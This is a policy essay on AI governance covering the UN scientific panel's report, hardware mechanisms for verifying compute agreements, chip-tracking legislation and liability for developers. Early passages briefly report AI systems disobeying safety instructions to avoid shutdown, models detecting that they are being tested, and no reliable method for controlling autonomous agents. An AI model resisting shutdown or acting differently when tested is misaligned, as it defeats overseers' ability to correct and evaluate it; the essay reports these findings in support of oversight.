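In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often detected that they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically.

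The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers many more topics, including farming, schools, jobs and children's rights. Its conclusions on extreme risks are similar. It found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had disobeyed safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

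Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late. Neither report recommends a policy. The UN panel's chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

The similarity between the reports is weaker confirmation than it seems. Bengio leads one body and co-leads the other, two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites that report as a source. Agreement between two separate groups of scientists using different evidence would be more persuasive.

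### Where the scientists disagree

The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and its report does this best on economics. In the most cautious forecast it cites, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In others, national income is 5% to 7% higher over the same period, and in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The evidence on jobs is also mixed. One study found that employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

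Readers learn much less about who disagrees on loss of control. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" but says that no member has to endorse every point. Computer scientists clearly don't all agree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has dismissed warnings that AI could threaten human existence. Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of playing down such disagreements. They want it to set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding, as the IPCC does with terms such as "very likely".

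A common objection to these panels is that experts mostly disagree about the future, which no review of existing data can settle. A survey that the UN panel describes supports this. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters predicted economic growth under several scenarios for AI progress, and most of their disagreement was within each scenario. People who assumed the same AI progress still expected very different growth, so better measurements of today's models would not bring their forecasts much closer together.

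Governments may not need scientists to agree on how large the risks are. Estimates of ozone loss varied by a factor of four or more, yet governments signed a treaty because they accepted that CFCs were accumulating and could destroy ozone, and because they could tighten the limits later. An AI agreement could similarly require, for example, that developers add certain safeguards once a model can do a particular dangerous thing. People could accept this rule whether they expect that ability next year or never. They would still have to agree on how to test for it, which is difficult when models recognise that they are being tested.

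### A yearly report on a fast technology

The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. In the year between two reports, that makes

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 at the slower rate, and 2^(12/4) = 8 at the faster one

Even at the slower rate, the length would grow more than a thousandfold over the IPCC's six-year cycle. A yearly report is much better, but its account of what AI can do will be badly out of date before the next one comes out.

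Other findings last longer. Developers still hold most of the evidence on safety, and models will probably continue to recognise when they are being tested. A panel can also publish between its main reports, as the Safety Report did with two updates in the year between its first two editions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups report every six months and whenever an urgent topic arose. The General Assembly settled on yearly reports with shorter briefs in between. According to Oweke, the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, so they make the panel more relevant but somewhat less credible.

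### Evidence that companies hold

Ozone scientists relied on chemical companies for production figures, but they could measure the atmosphere without the companies' cooperation, as a British team did over Antarctica. AI researchers depend much more on the industry they are assessing. The UN panel found that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

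The panel can't do much about this itself, because it reviews existing research and has no power to demand documents or inspect a model. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about AI's abilities, without explaining how it corrects for possible bias. This is a serious weakness, though it affects some findings more than others. A company has an obvious reason to exaggerate what its model can do for customers, but less reason to invent evidence that the model disobeys instructions. The evidence companies leave out is a greater worry than what they might exaggerate or invent.

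National laws could help by requiring developers to report incidents or open their models to outside assessors, whose findings a panel could use. Without such laws, the scientists may reach agreement without having all the relevant facts.

### Have the reports changed what governments do?

When the UN panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that leaders could no longer claim to lack scientific data, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded. Five days later the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended.

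The panel's warnings about losing control had little visible effect there. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and children, and the need for cooperation. None of them concerns catastrophic risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the meeting, governments had ranked building their own capacity as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity first is reasonable for a country with few data centres and no frontier developer, but it also made the report's material on AI control the least relevant part for much of its audience.

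Several participants in the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues held later in July gave a more favourable picture. They said the report had moved the UN's conversation beyond capacity and into safety and security. They also saw views converging across forums, partly because of the two scientific reports. These were anonymous impressions from people who follow AI governance closely, so they are weak evidence about governments in general.

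Laws provide firmer evidence. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report certain incidents, and these rules draw on both the state's own expert study and the *International AI Safety Report*. Participants in the July discussion said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems) also appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has given two rival countries some common vocabulary, though that is far from agreement on rules.

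Chinese official statements about extreme risk began before the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that mentioned AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. The report's interim version, published that May, may have influenced the framework, but governments had accepted in principle that AI could be catastrophic when they signed the Bletchley Declaration, before any version of the report appeared.

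China supports the UN panel and has two members on it. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary by a centre at Fudan University, praises the panel's report for making poorer countries central to AI governance. This is an academic view, but it resembles the government's message in July, when Chinese officials presented China as a partner that helps other countries build AI. Participants in the July discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI. Some thought recent American models and policies had already begun to change the policymakers' position.

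### Reports or events?

Those participants were describing a rival explanation, that governments respond to incidents and new abilities and would have done so without any panel. The American record from the first half of 2026 supports it. In February the United States withheld its name from the Safety Report and voted against the UN panel. In April Anthropic's Mythos Preview found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years. In May the government's testing centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, whose danger Mythos had just made obvious.

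All of this happened before the UN panel published anything. Mythos may not have caused the change, because the testing centre had already made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. But the change shows that a government can reject the international reports and still act on one of the risks they describe. In Geneva in July, the American delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth.

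Events probably draw attention to a risk, while scientific reports help governments decide what to do about it. The Antarctic ozone hole was also a shock, and it drew far more public attention than any assessment, but governments needed scientists to connect it to CFCs before they agreed to end production. California used the *International AI Safety Report* in a similar way, to help decide what a law should cover. After an AI incident such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests of unreleased models, governments would also need to know whether one company had made a mistake or whether any sufficiently capable model might do the same thing.

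### How long agreement might take

How long a report takes is fairly predictable. The first full edition of the Safety Report came out 14 months after the Bletchley summit. Governments promised the UN panel in September 2024 and can expect its first full report in 2027. Within a year or two of starting, such a panel can probably get most experts to agree on narrow questions about the present, such as whether safety tests are reliable. It is much less likely to settle how soon AI will become dangerous.

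Government acceptance is less reliable because it depends on who is in office. The United States has more of the relevant developers than any other country, and its current government opposes the UN panel. The panel members' terms end on 11 February 2029, three weeks after the next American president takes office, so a friendlier administration would arrive just as the panel needed new members. The Geneva dialogue is even less secure, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more meeting, in May 2027.

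Governments take an unpredictable amount of time to agree on action. On ozone, they agreed 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, while climate negotiators are still struggling after more than three decades. Having a panel already in place can at least save the time spent setting one up. The UN took 22 months to get from promising a panel to a preliminary report, and the panel's work took only about three of those months. If a serious incident made governments want a common account of what had gone wrong, they could have one within a few months, provided the company involved let the scientists see the evidence.

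## Can hardware make agreements about AI verifiable?

A scientific panel depends on evidence that companies choose to share. A government checking on a rival has a harder task because the rival protects strategic secrets as well as commercial ones. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone".

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are an attempt to get around this problem. They are functions built into or attached to AI chips that report on or limit how people use the chips. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, they would raise the chance of detecting a violation while revealing less than a human visitor would see.

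Suppose two governments agree that nobody in either country will train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without telling the other side. To check this, each government needs to know where the other's chips are, how many can work together, what they are running, and whether declared training runs happened as described.

| What to check | Mechanism | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
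| Where chips are | Signal delay, with a signed reply | A rough location |
| How many work together | Limits on the links between chips | The layout of the network |
| What they run | Metering and signed attestation | The amount of computation, and which software ran |
| Whether a declared run took place | Re-running random samples | Some code and data, unless a neutral data centre protects them |
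| Any of these | A programmable guarantee (flexHEG) | Ideally, only the answer to an agreed question |

### Finding a chip by signal delay

A smuggler can lie about where a chip is, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A location check uses this limit in three steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the result.
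3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The signature is a simple form of attestation, a cryptographic statement that only this chip could have produced. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. For a round trip of 5 milliseconds, that is

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s / 2 = 750 km at the speed of light

200,000 km/s × 0.005 s / 2 = 500 km through optical fibre

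If a server in Singapore received a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, a cautious verifier would assume the chip could be up to 750 km away, because radio links can be faster than fibre. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The verifier couldn't tell whether the chip was in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, but could rule out China. Replies to several servers would narrow the area.

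*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 possible mechanisms, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness of this check is its secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would not have caught Chinese developers who legally rented chips in Malaysia.

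### Limiting the links between chips

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that repeatedly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the model's weights. Answering users' questions with a finished model takes much less communication, because only text has to enter and leave the group of chips that holds the model. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else.

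The difference in traffic is enormous. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a full exchange is 2,000 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabyte per second, it would take

2,000 / 1 = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

Ordinary training makes such an exchange every few seconds, so the limit would make it impractically slow. A connection a hundred times slower would need more than two days per exchange but could still carry over a million words of text every second.

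However, developers are learning to train with less communication. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers spread across continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether such methods can work at the frontier, where models are far larger, but Ansari cites research in which large training runs needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A bandwidth limit based on today's training methods could soon be too high, so governments would need to set it far lower, close to what users' text requires.

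### Measuring and identifying the work

Metering means counting the operations that a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. One more secure design would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with roughly 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up

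10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the H100's transistors. Each circuit would have an allowance of computation and would stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out.

Even very good metering leaves a difficult accounting problem. In training, an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the forbidden run in the example would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

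That is about 32,000 chips for 90 days. Now suppose a country has a million such chips and can account for 99% of their time. The missing 1% adds up over a year to

1,000,000 × 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 million chip-days

which is enough for a forbidden run, provided that the chips involved can be made to work together. A verifier of a large country therefore has to account for nearly everything, or also limit the links between chips.

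Attestation can show what the counted operations were for. Some chips can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't see into. The chip then signs a statement that identifies the program. A developer could use this statement to prove, without handing over a model's weights, that it ran an agreed safety test on that model. Ansari thinks the existing technology suits checks on a single chip better than training runs on thousands.

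Outside observers can also learn something from a data centre's electricity use and network traffic. In one study that Ansari describes, software identified AI training from these signs with 95% accuracy. But the users in the study weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on people who are.

### Re-running parts of a declared training run

A developer might declare a permitted training run and secretly do something else with the same chips. A verifier can check the declaration without repeating the whole run:

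1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives the verifier a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. After the run, the verifier picks a few segments at random.
3. The developer supplies the code, the data and the saved weights from the start of each segment.
4. The verifier trains the model through that segment again and checks that the result matches the next saved copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

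If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 5% are false, 60 samples give

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

For a run with 10,000 segments, those 60 would take 0.6% of the original computation. The method can expose false entries in the developer's records, but it can't find chips that the developer left out, so a verifier still needs a complete account of the chips.

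The developer would also give a rival its code, data and weights. To address this, Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they concede is "a tall order".

### A programmable guarantee

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), combines all these functions. It places a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. The second processor monitors the instructions and data that pass to and from the chip. It can count operations, compare the chip's memory with a declared workload, or restrict which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip.

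"Flexible" means governments could change the rules without replacing the hardware. An agreement might begin with a limit on training and later add a requirement to run certain safety tests. The device could also support claims that something did not happen, by showing that permitted work took up all of the chip's time. The design's most attractive feature for verification is that the outside world would learn little beyond whether the chip had followed the rule. This also means both sides would have to trust the device completely, because neither could see the evidence behind its results.

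### How soon the mechanisms could be ready

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research, and speculative. These ratings sometimes look more pessimistic than Scher and Thiergart's.

| Mechanism | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Deployable now | Could start immediately |
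| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software; a version that resists tampering needs research | Probably needs better chip security |
| Limits on links | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | – |
| Re-running samples | Needs research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
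| FlexHEG | Needs research | Under two years to design and test one version |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess whole agreements. They judge that governments could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

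These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they are answers to different questions. Ansari rates the most advanced publicly documented version and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree. Scher and Thiergart ask what governments with strong political will could do if they also let inspectors in. Their two-year estimate for flexHEG covers designing and testing a device that technicians could add to existing chips, whereas Ansari's longer estimate includes the time for new chips to replace old ones.

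Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions: training can be spread over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover even that work. They are still optimistic about verification because they combine several mechanisms and allow five years of investment. Those five years start when governments fund the work, which they have barely begun to do. Engineers could begin before diplomats agree on a treaty, as seismologists did when they developed monitoring for a nuclear test ban.

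The three sources are not fully independent. Scher co-wrote Harack's report, as did Onni Aarne, whose development times Ansari cites. All three sources rely on expert judgement, because nobody has yet built a working system of this kind at full scale.

### The chips already in use

A rule that every new chip must carry a mechanism resembles the rule that every new tanker must have separate ballast tanks. It makes compliance easy to check at the factory but does nothing about older equipment. AI chips at least multiply much faster than tankers. If the stock doubles every year and every new chip carries the mechanism, the share of chips covered after *n* years is

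1 − 1/2ⁿ

or 50% after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. Retiring old chips would raise these figures, and manufacturers outside the scheme would lower them. If outsiders made a tenth of all new chips, coverage after three years would be about 79%.

These percentages understate the problem. After three years the total stock is eight times as large, so the uncovered 12.5% equals the entire original stock. Anyone who controlled those chips could still train whatever people can train today, and probably something better, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls at the moderate rate of three times a year, the old chips could do after three years what would take 27 times as many chips today.

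This makes devices that technicians can add to existing chips much more valuable than a mechanism available only in future chips. It also means any agreement in the next few years will need people to monitor the existing chips.

### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Scher and Thiergart's most useful finding is that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They can inspect the cables to confirm that each group of chips has only a slow connection to the others. If the operator lets them see its code for a while, they can learn what its ordinary work looks like and later recognise departures from it. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers can also reveal secret projects, which no mechanism on a declared chip would detect.

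Ansari agrees that inspections face no technical obstacle, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The loss of secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe is a bigger drawback. Governments could reduce it by keeping large AI data centres away from sensitive sites, and by adapting the "managed access" that negotiators developed for chemical plants.

An embedded evaluator is an outside inspector with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. The evaluator would have a badge and a company account, read plans and experiment logs, talk to engineers and test models during training. They could notice things that no chip can record, such as staff making a safety test too easy or managers ignoring a bad result. A company could admit evaluators within weeks, without replacing any chips. But an evaluator learns trade secrets, may become too sympathetic to colleagues,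 and can't work effectively if the company withholds important documents.

American regulators have stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants for decades. The precedent between rivals is more limited. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They monitored what left the gates and had no general access to the work inside. An evaluator from a rival state inside a frontier developer would see far more, so embedded evaluators seem better suited to national regulation. Rival states would probably be more willing to accept inspectors at the gates and monitoring devices inside.

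### What exists in December 2026

Location checks are the mechanism closest to wide use, mainly because Congress wants to stop chip smuggling. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to a press release from the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga. By early December it had still not passed, but it might do so as part of the annual defence bill. An advocate of AI safety laws quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%.

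The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the customer's site would count as well as devices, and that the department chooses which to require. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so a customer could move chips back before the auditors arrived. The objection is sensible, but the department could largely meet it by requiring short-notice visits or location checks.

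In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

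Foster's claims about the basic technology are credible. He is a physicist who has designed computer chips, and independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's products already contain much of what tracking requires. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says prototype location checks already run on H100 chips. The industry may still be right that nobody has tested such a system worldwide against skilled smugglers. But the trade associations wanted that test before any requirement took effect, and a worldwide test is hard to run without first deploying the system.

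Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive faced questions in Congress. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

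Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, while the smuggling estimate implies that China has 750,000 or more smuggled chips. The requirement should expand that coverage, and it makes it harder to argue that location reports are infeasible. But it is one company's condition of sale, not a treaty mechanism. The information goes to American auditors, so it doesn't show China what the United States is doing with its own chips.

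### Tampering, surveillance, hidden chips and mistrust

Anyone who owns a chip has unlimited time to attack it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid reporting to look mostly for software weaknesses, and well-funded criminal groups to attempt physical attacks on some chips. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on any single chip. But altering thousands one at a time is impractical and might leave traces. If someone had altered 1% of a country's chips, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they could recognise the change. So the protection need not be perfect, as long as tampering is slow and visible. A hidden flaw planted in the design or at the factory would be worse, because every chip would have it and inspectors comparing chips would see nothing unusual.

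Companies and civil-liberties groups have reason to fear surveillance. A location check reveals little, since it only places a chip within a circle several hundred kilometres wide, and a cloud company already knows more than that about its own equipment. Metering and workload checks are more intrusive, and Ansari accepts that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. An oppressive government could also use a chip registry to decide who may use AI. Rules that cover only very large groups of chips would spare most users, though the spread of distributed training makes it harder to exempt small sites.

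Secret stocks are a more serious problem for an agreement in the near future. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. This is feasible for new chips because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced ones, but it can't locate chips that have already disappeared. If the restricted chips smuggled into China are at least as fast as H100s, there are enough of them for more than twenty of the forbidden training runs in the example. China could declare them as part of an agreement, but the United States could check the declaration only against rough estimates. Large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, which would help intelligence agencies find some of the undeclared chips.

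A country may also refuse to rely on chips that a rival designed. Beijing had already denounced the American chip bills by July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. Whoever issued those licences could shut down another country's data centres. Supporters of flexHEG propose publishing the design of the second processor so anyone can examine it, and requiring several governments to approve changes to its rules. Harack and colleagues' scheme relies on simple verification devices that technicians would install in data centres, separately from the AI chips. Each side could then inspect the devices, or build some itself, without trusting everything inside an American chip.

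## Would legal liability lead developers to support safety rules?

Developers influence whether governments adopt safety rules. American chemical companies lobbied for the treaty that sends inspectors into their plants, while drug companies never backed inspections for biological weapons. Legal liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, might give AI developers a reason to support safety rules, as the chemical companies supported the treaty.

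Supporters of liability expect a company that must pay for accidents to take more care to avoid them. They also expect it to want public rules, because rules can cap what it owes, settle how much care is enough, or put the same costs on its rivals. Most legal scholarship is about care, but the demand for rules matters more if the aim is a regime that producers accept.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

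Under negligence, a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the harm, and *P* is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that harm. The injured person has to show what the developer failed to do, which is difficult when the evidence is in the developer's files.

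Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. For example, a company that damages a house while blasting rock must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of a model bill, proposes the same rule for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

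Product liability falls between the two. The injured person has to prove a defect in how the company made the product, designed it or warned about its dangers, but not that the company was careless. When the claim is about the design, many American courts ask whether a safer one was feasible at a reasonable cost, which raises many of the same questions as a negligence claim.

### A harm larger than the company

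None of these rules works properly when the harm exceeds everything the company could pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm:

Expected harm: 1% × $5,000 billion = $50 billion

Expected liability: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion at most

Now suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk.

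Saving to society: 0.5% × $5,000 billion = $25 billion

Saving to the firm: 0.5% × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

Under Hand's formula, the firm is clearly negligent if it skips the measure, because the measure costs $10 billion and would prevent $25 billion in expected harm. But the firm still saves $7.5 billion a year by skipping it, because bankruptcy limits what courts can collect. Liability alone would make the measure financially worthwhile only for a firm valued at more than $2 trillion.

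The example shows how little the threat of a lawsuit adds to executives' other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival. Those reasons could still lead them to take the risk seriously. For smaller harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, the company can pay the damages in full, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't have this weakness.

### What a company would give for a cap

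Liability too weak to make a firm buy a safety measure may still be strong enough to make it accept a rule. If the measure cost $4 billion a year instead of $10 billion but saved the firm only $2.5 billion in expected liability, the firm still wouldn't buy it. But a legislature could offer to cap the firm's liability at $50 billion if the firm adopts the measure.

| | Cost of the measure | Expected liability | Total yearly cost to the firm |
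|---|---|---|---|
| No measure, no cap | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Measure, no cap | $4 billion | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Measure in exchange for a cap | $4 billion | $0.25 billion | $4.25 billion |
| Cap with no conditions | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The firm prefers accepting safety rules in exchange for a liability cap to its present position, and the public faces half the risk, though victims of a catastrophe would collect much less. But the firm would much prefer a cap without the rules. Whether liability leads developers to support safety rules or just immunity therefore depends on whether legislators insist on the rules in return for the cap.

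The exchange also has a maximum price. No cap can save this firm more than $5 billion a year, so no cap would persuade it to accept the $10 billion measure. Legislators have little to offer when the law is uncertain. If courts seemed likely to hold the firm liable only one time in five, its expected liability would be $1 billion, and it would reject even the $4 billion measure.

Companies may also want a rule that defines due care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when frontier developers acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those standards. A developer that already meets them would gain if the law adopted them, because it would know what the law required and careless competitors would have to meet the same standards. The risk is that developers respond by promising less in public.

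Competition gives developers another reason to support safety rules, since a developer that spends money on safety loses ground to rivals that don't. Courts can't easily hold a Chinese company liable when anyone can download its model's weights. They also can't do much about racing. One lab's advance may push others to take less care, but LawAI, a legal research institute, published an argument that it would be neither fair nor practical to make the first lab pay for what the others then do. A rule that covers every developer would help with both problems, but competition would give developers a reason to want one even if nobody could sue them.

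### Insurance, near misses and shared cover

Several proposals would make liability a stronger deterrent. The simplest is compulsory insurance. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the best-known advocate of AI liability, proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurers can inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, and a small developer that couldn't get insurance couldn't train a dangerous model.

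However, insurers have too little money to cover the largest risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives an example in which they could cover most or all of a loss of about $20 billion. An insurer would expect to pay out 1% of that, or $200 million, a year. A safety measure that halved the risk could cut the premium by about $100 million, a trivial saving if the measure cost $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would do more to screen small developers than to restrain a very large one.

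In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's actual loss. Courts would award them after a near miss, a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, while the company can still pay. If a near miss has a 20% chance of happening each year, the award that would make the firm face the full expected harm is

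$50 billion / 0.20 = $250 billion

The firm could just about pay this. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, the award would take everything the firm owns, and at 5% it would exceed that. The firm can therefore pay only if near misses are at least ten times as common as the catastrophe, because the catastrophe would do ten times as much damage as the firm is worth.

American law is a serious obstacle to awards this large. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, while $250 billion after a $100 million accident would be 2,500 times the loss. Weil accepts that courts or legislatures would have to change the rules. Weil also concedes, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil proposes basing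 the award on how closely the risk of small accidents tracks the risk of catastrophe, but a court would need to know a great deal about AI to work that out. Courts would also have no near misses to punish if a catastrophe came without warning.

Shared cover has the strongest effect on a company's attitude to rules. Imagine five firms like the one in the example, each of which promises $100 billion towards an accident at any of the others. A rule that halves everyone's risk now saves each firm

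0.5% × $500 billion + 4 × 0.5% × $100 billion = $4.5 billion

a year, compared with $2.5 billion if it were liable only for its own accidents. Victims would still receive less than a fifth of their losses. But every firm would have a financial reason to care how its rivals behave, and would find a common rule nearly twice as valuable.

### Workplaces, reactors, tankers and vaccines

Four American industries faced rising liability and got new laws in response. They vary in how far they came to support safety rules.

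In the nineteenth century, an injured worker had to prove that the employer was negligent, and usually lost. In the early 1900s several states weakened employers' legal defences, and awards grew. The National Association of Manufacturers then endorsed workers' compensation, under which injured workers received fixed payments without proving fault but gave up the right to sue. Most states adopted it between 1911 and 1920. In 1913 companies founded what became the National Safety Council, and in Wisconsin employers helped a state commission write its safety codes.

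This is the best case for the second effect, though U.S. Steel had started its safety programme before the compensation laws. Employers mostly supported codes they had helped to draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce fought a proposed federal safety law in 1968. The laws' effect on accidents was also uneven. The economic historian Price Fishback found that coal mine deaths rose after states introduced compensation.

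Nuclear companies first wanted protection from liability. Reactor makers told Congress that they wouldn't risk their whole business on one accident, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act limited liability to $560 million, most of it covered by the government. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that every operator pays into after a serious accident at any plant. The liability limit is now about $16 billion. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators founded an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

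Nuclear operators came to support demanding safety standards 22 years after they got their liability cap, when a partial meltdown shocked them. The liability pool gave them a reason to watch one another, but they were probably moved more by fear that a second accident would close the whole industry.

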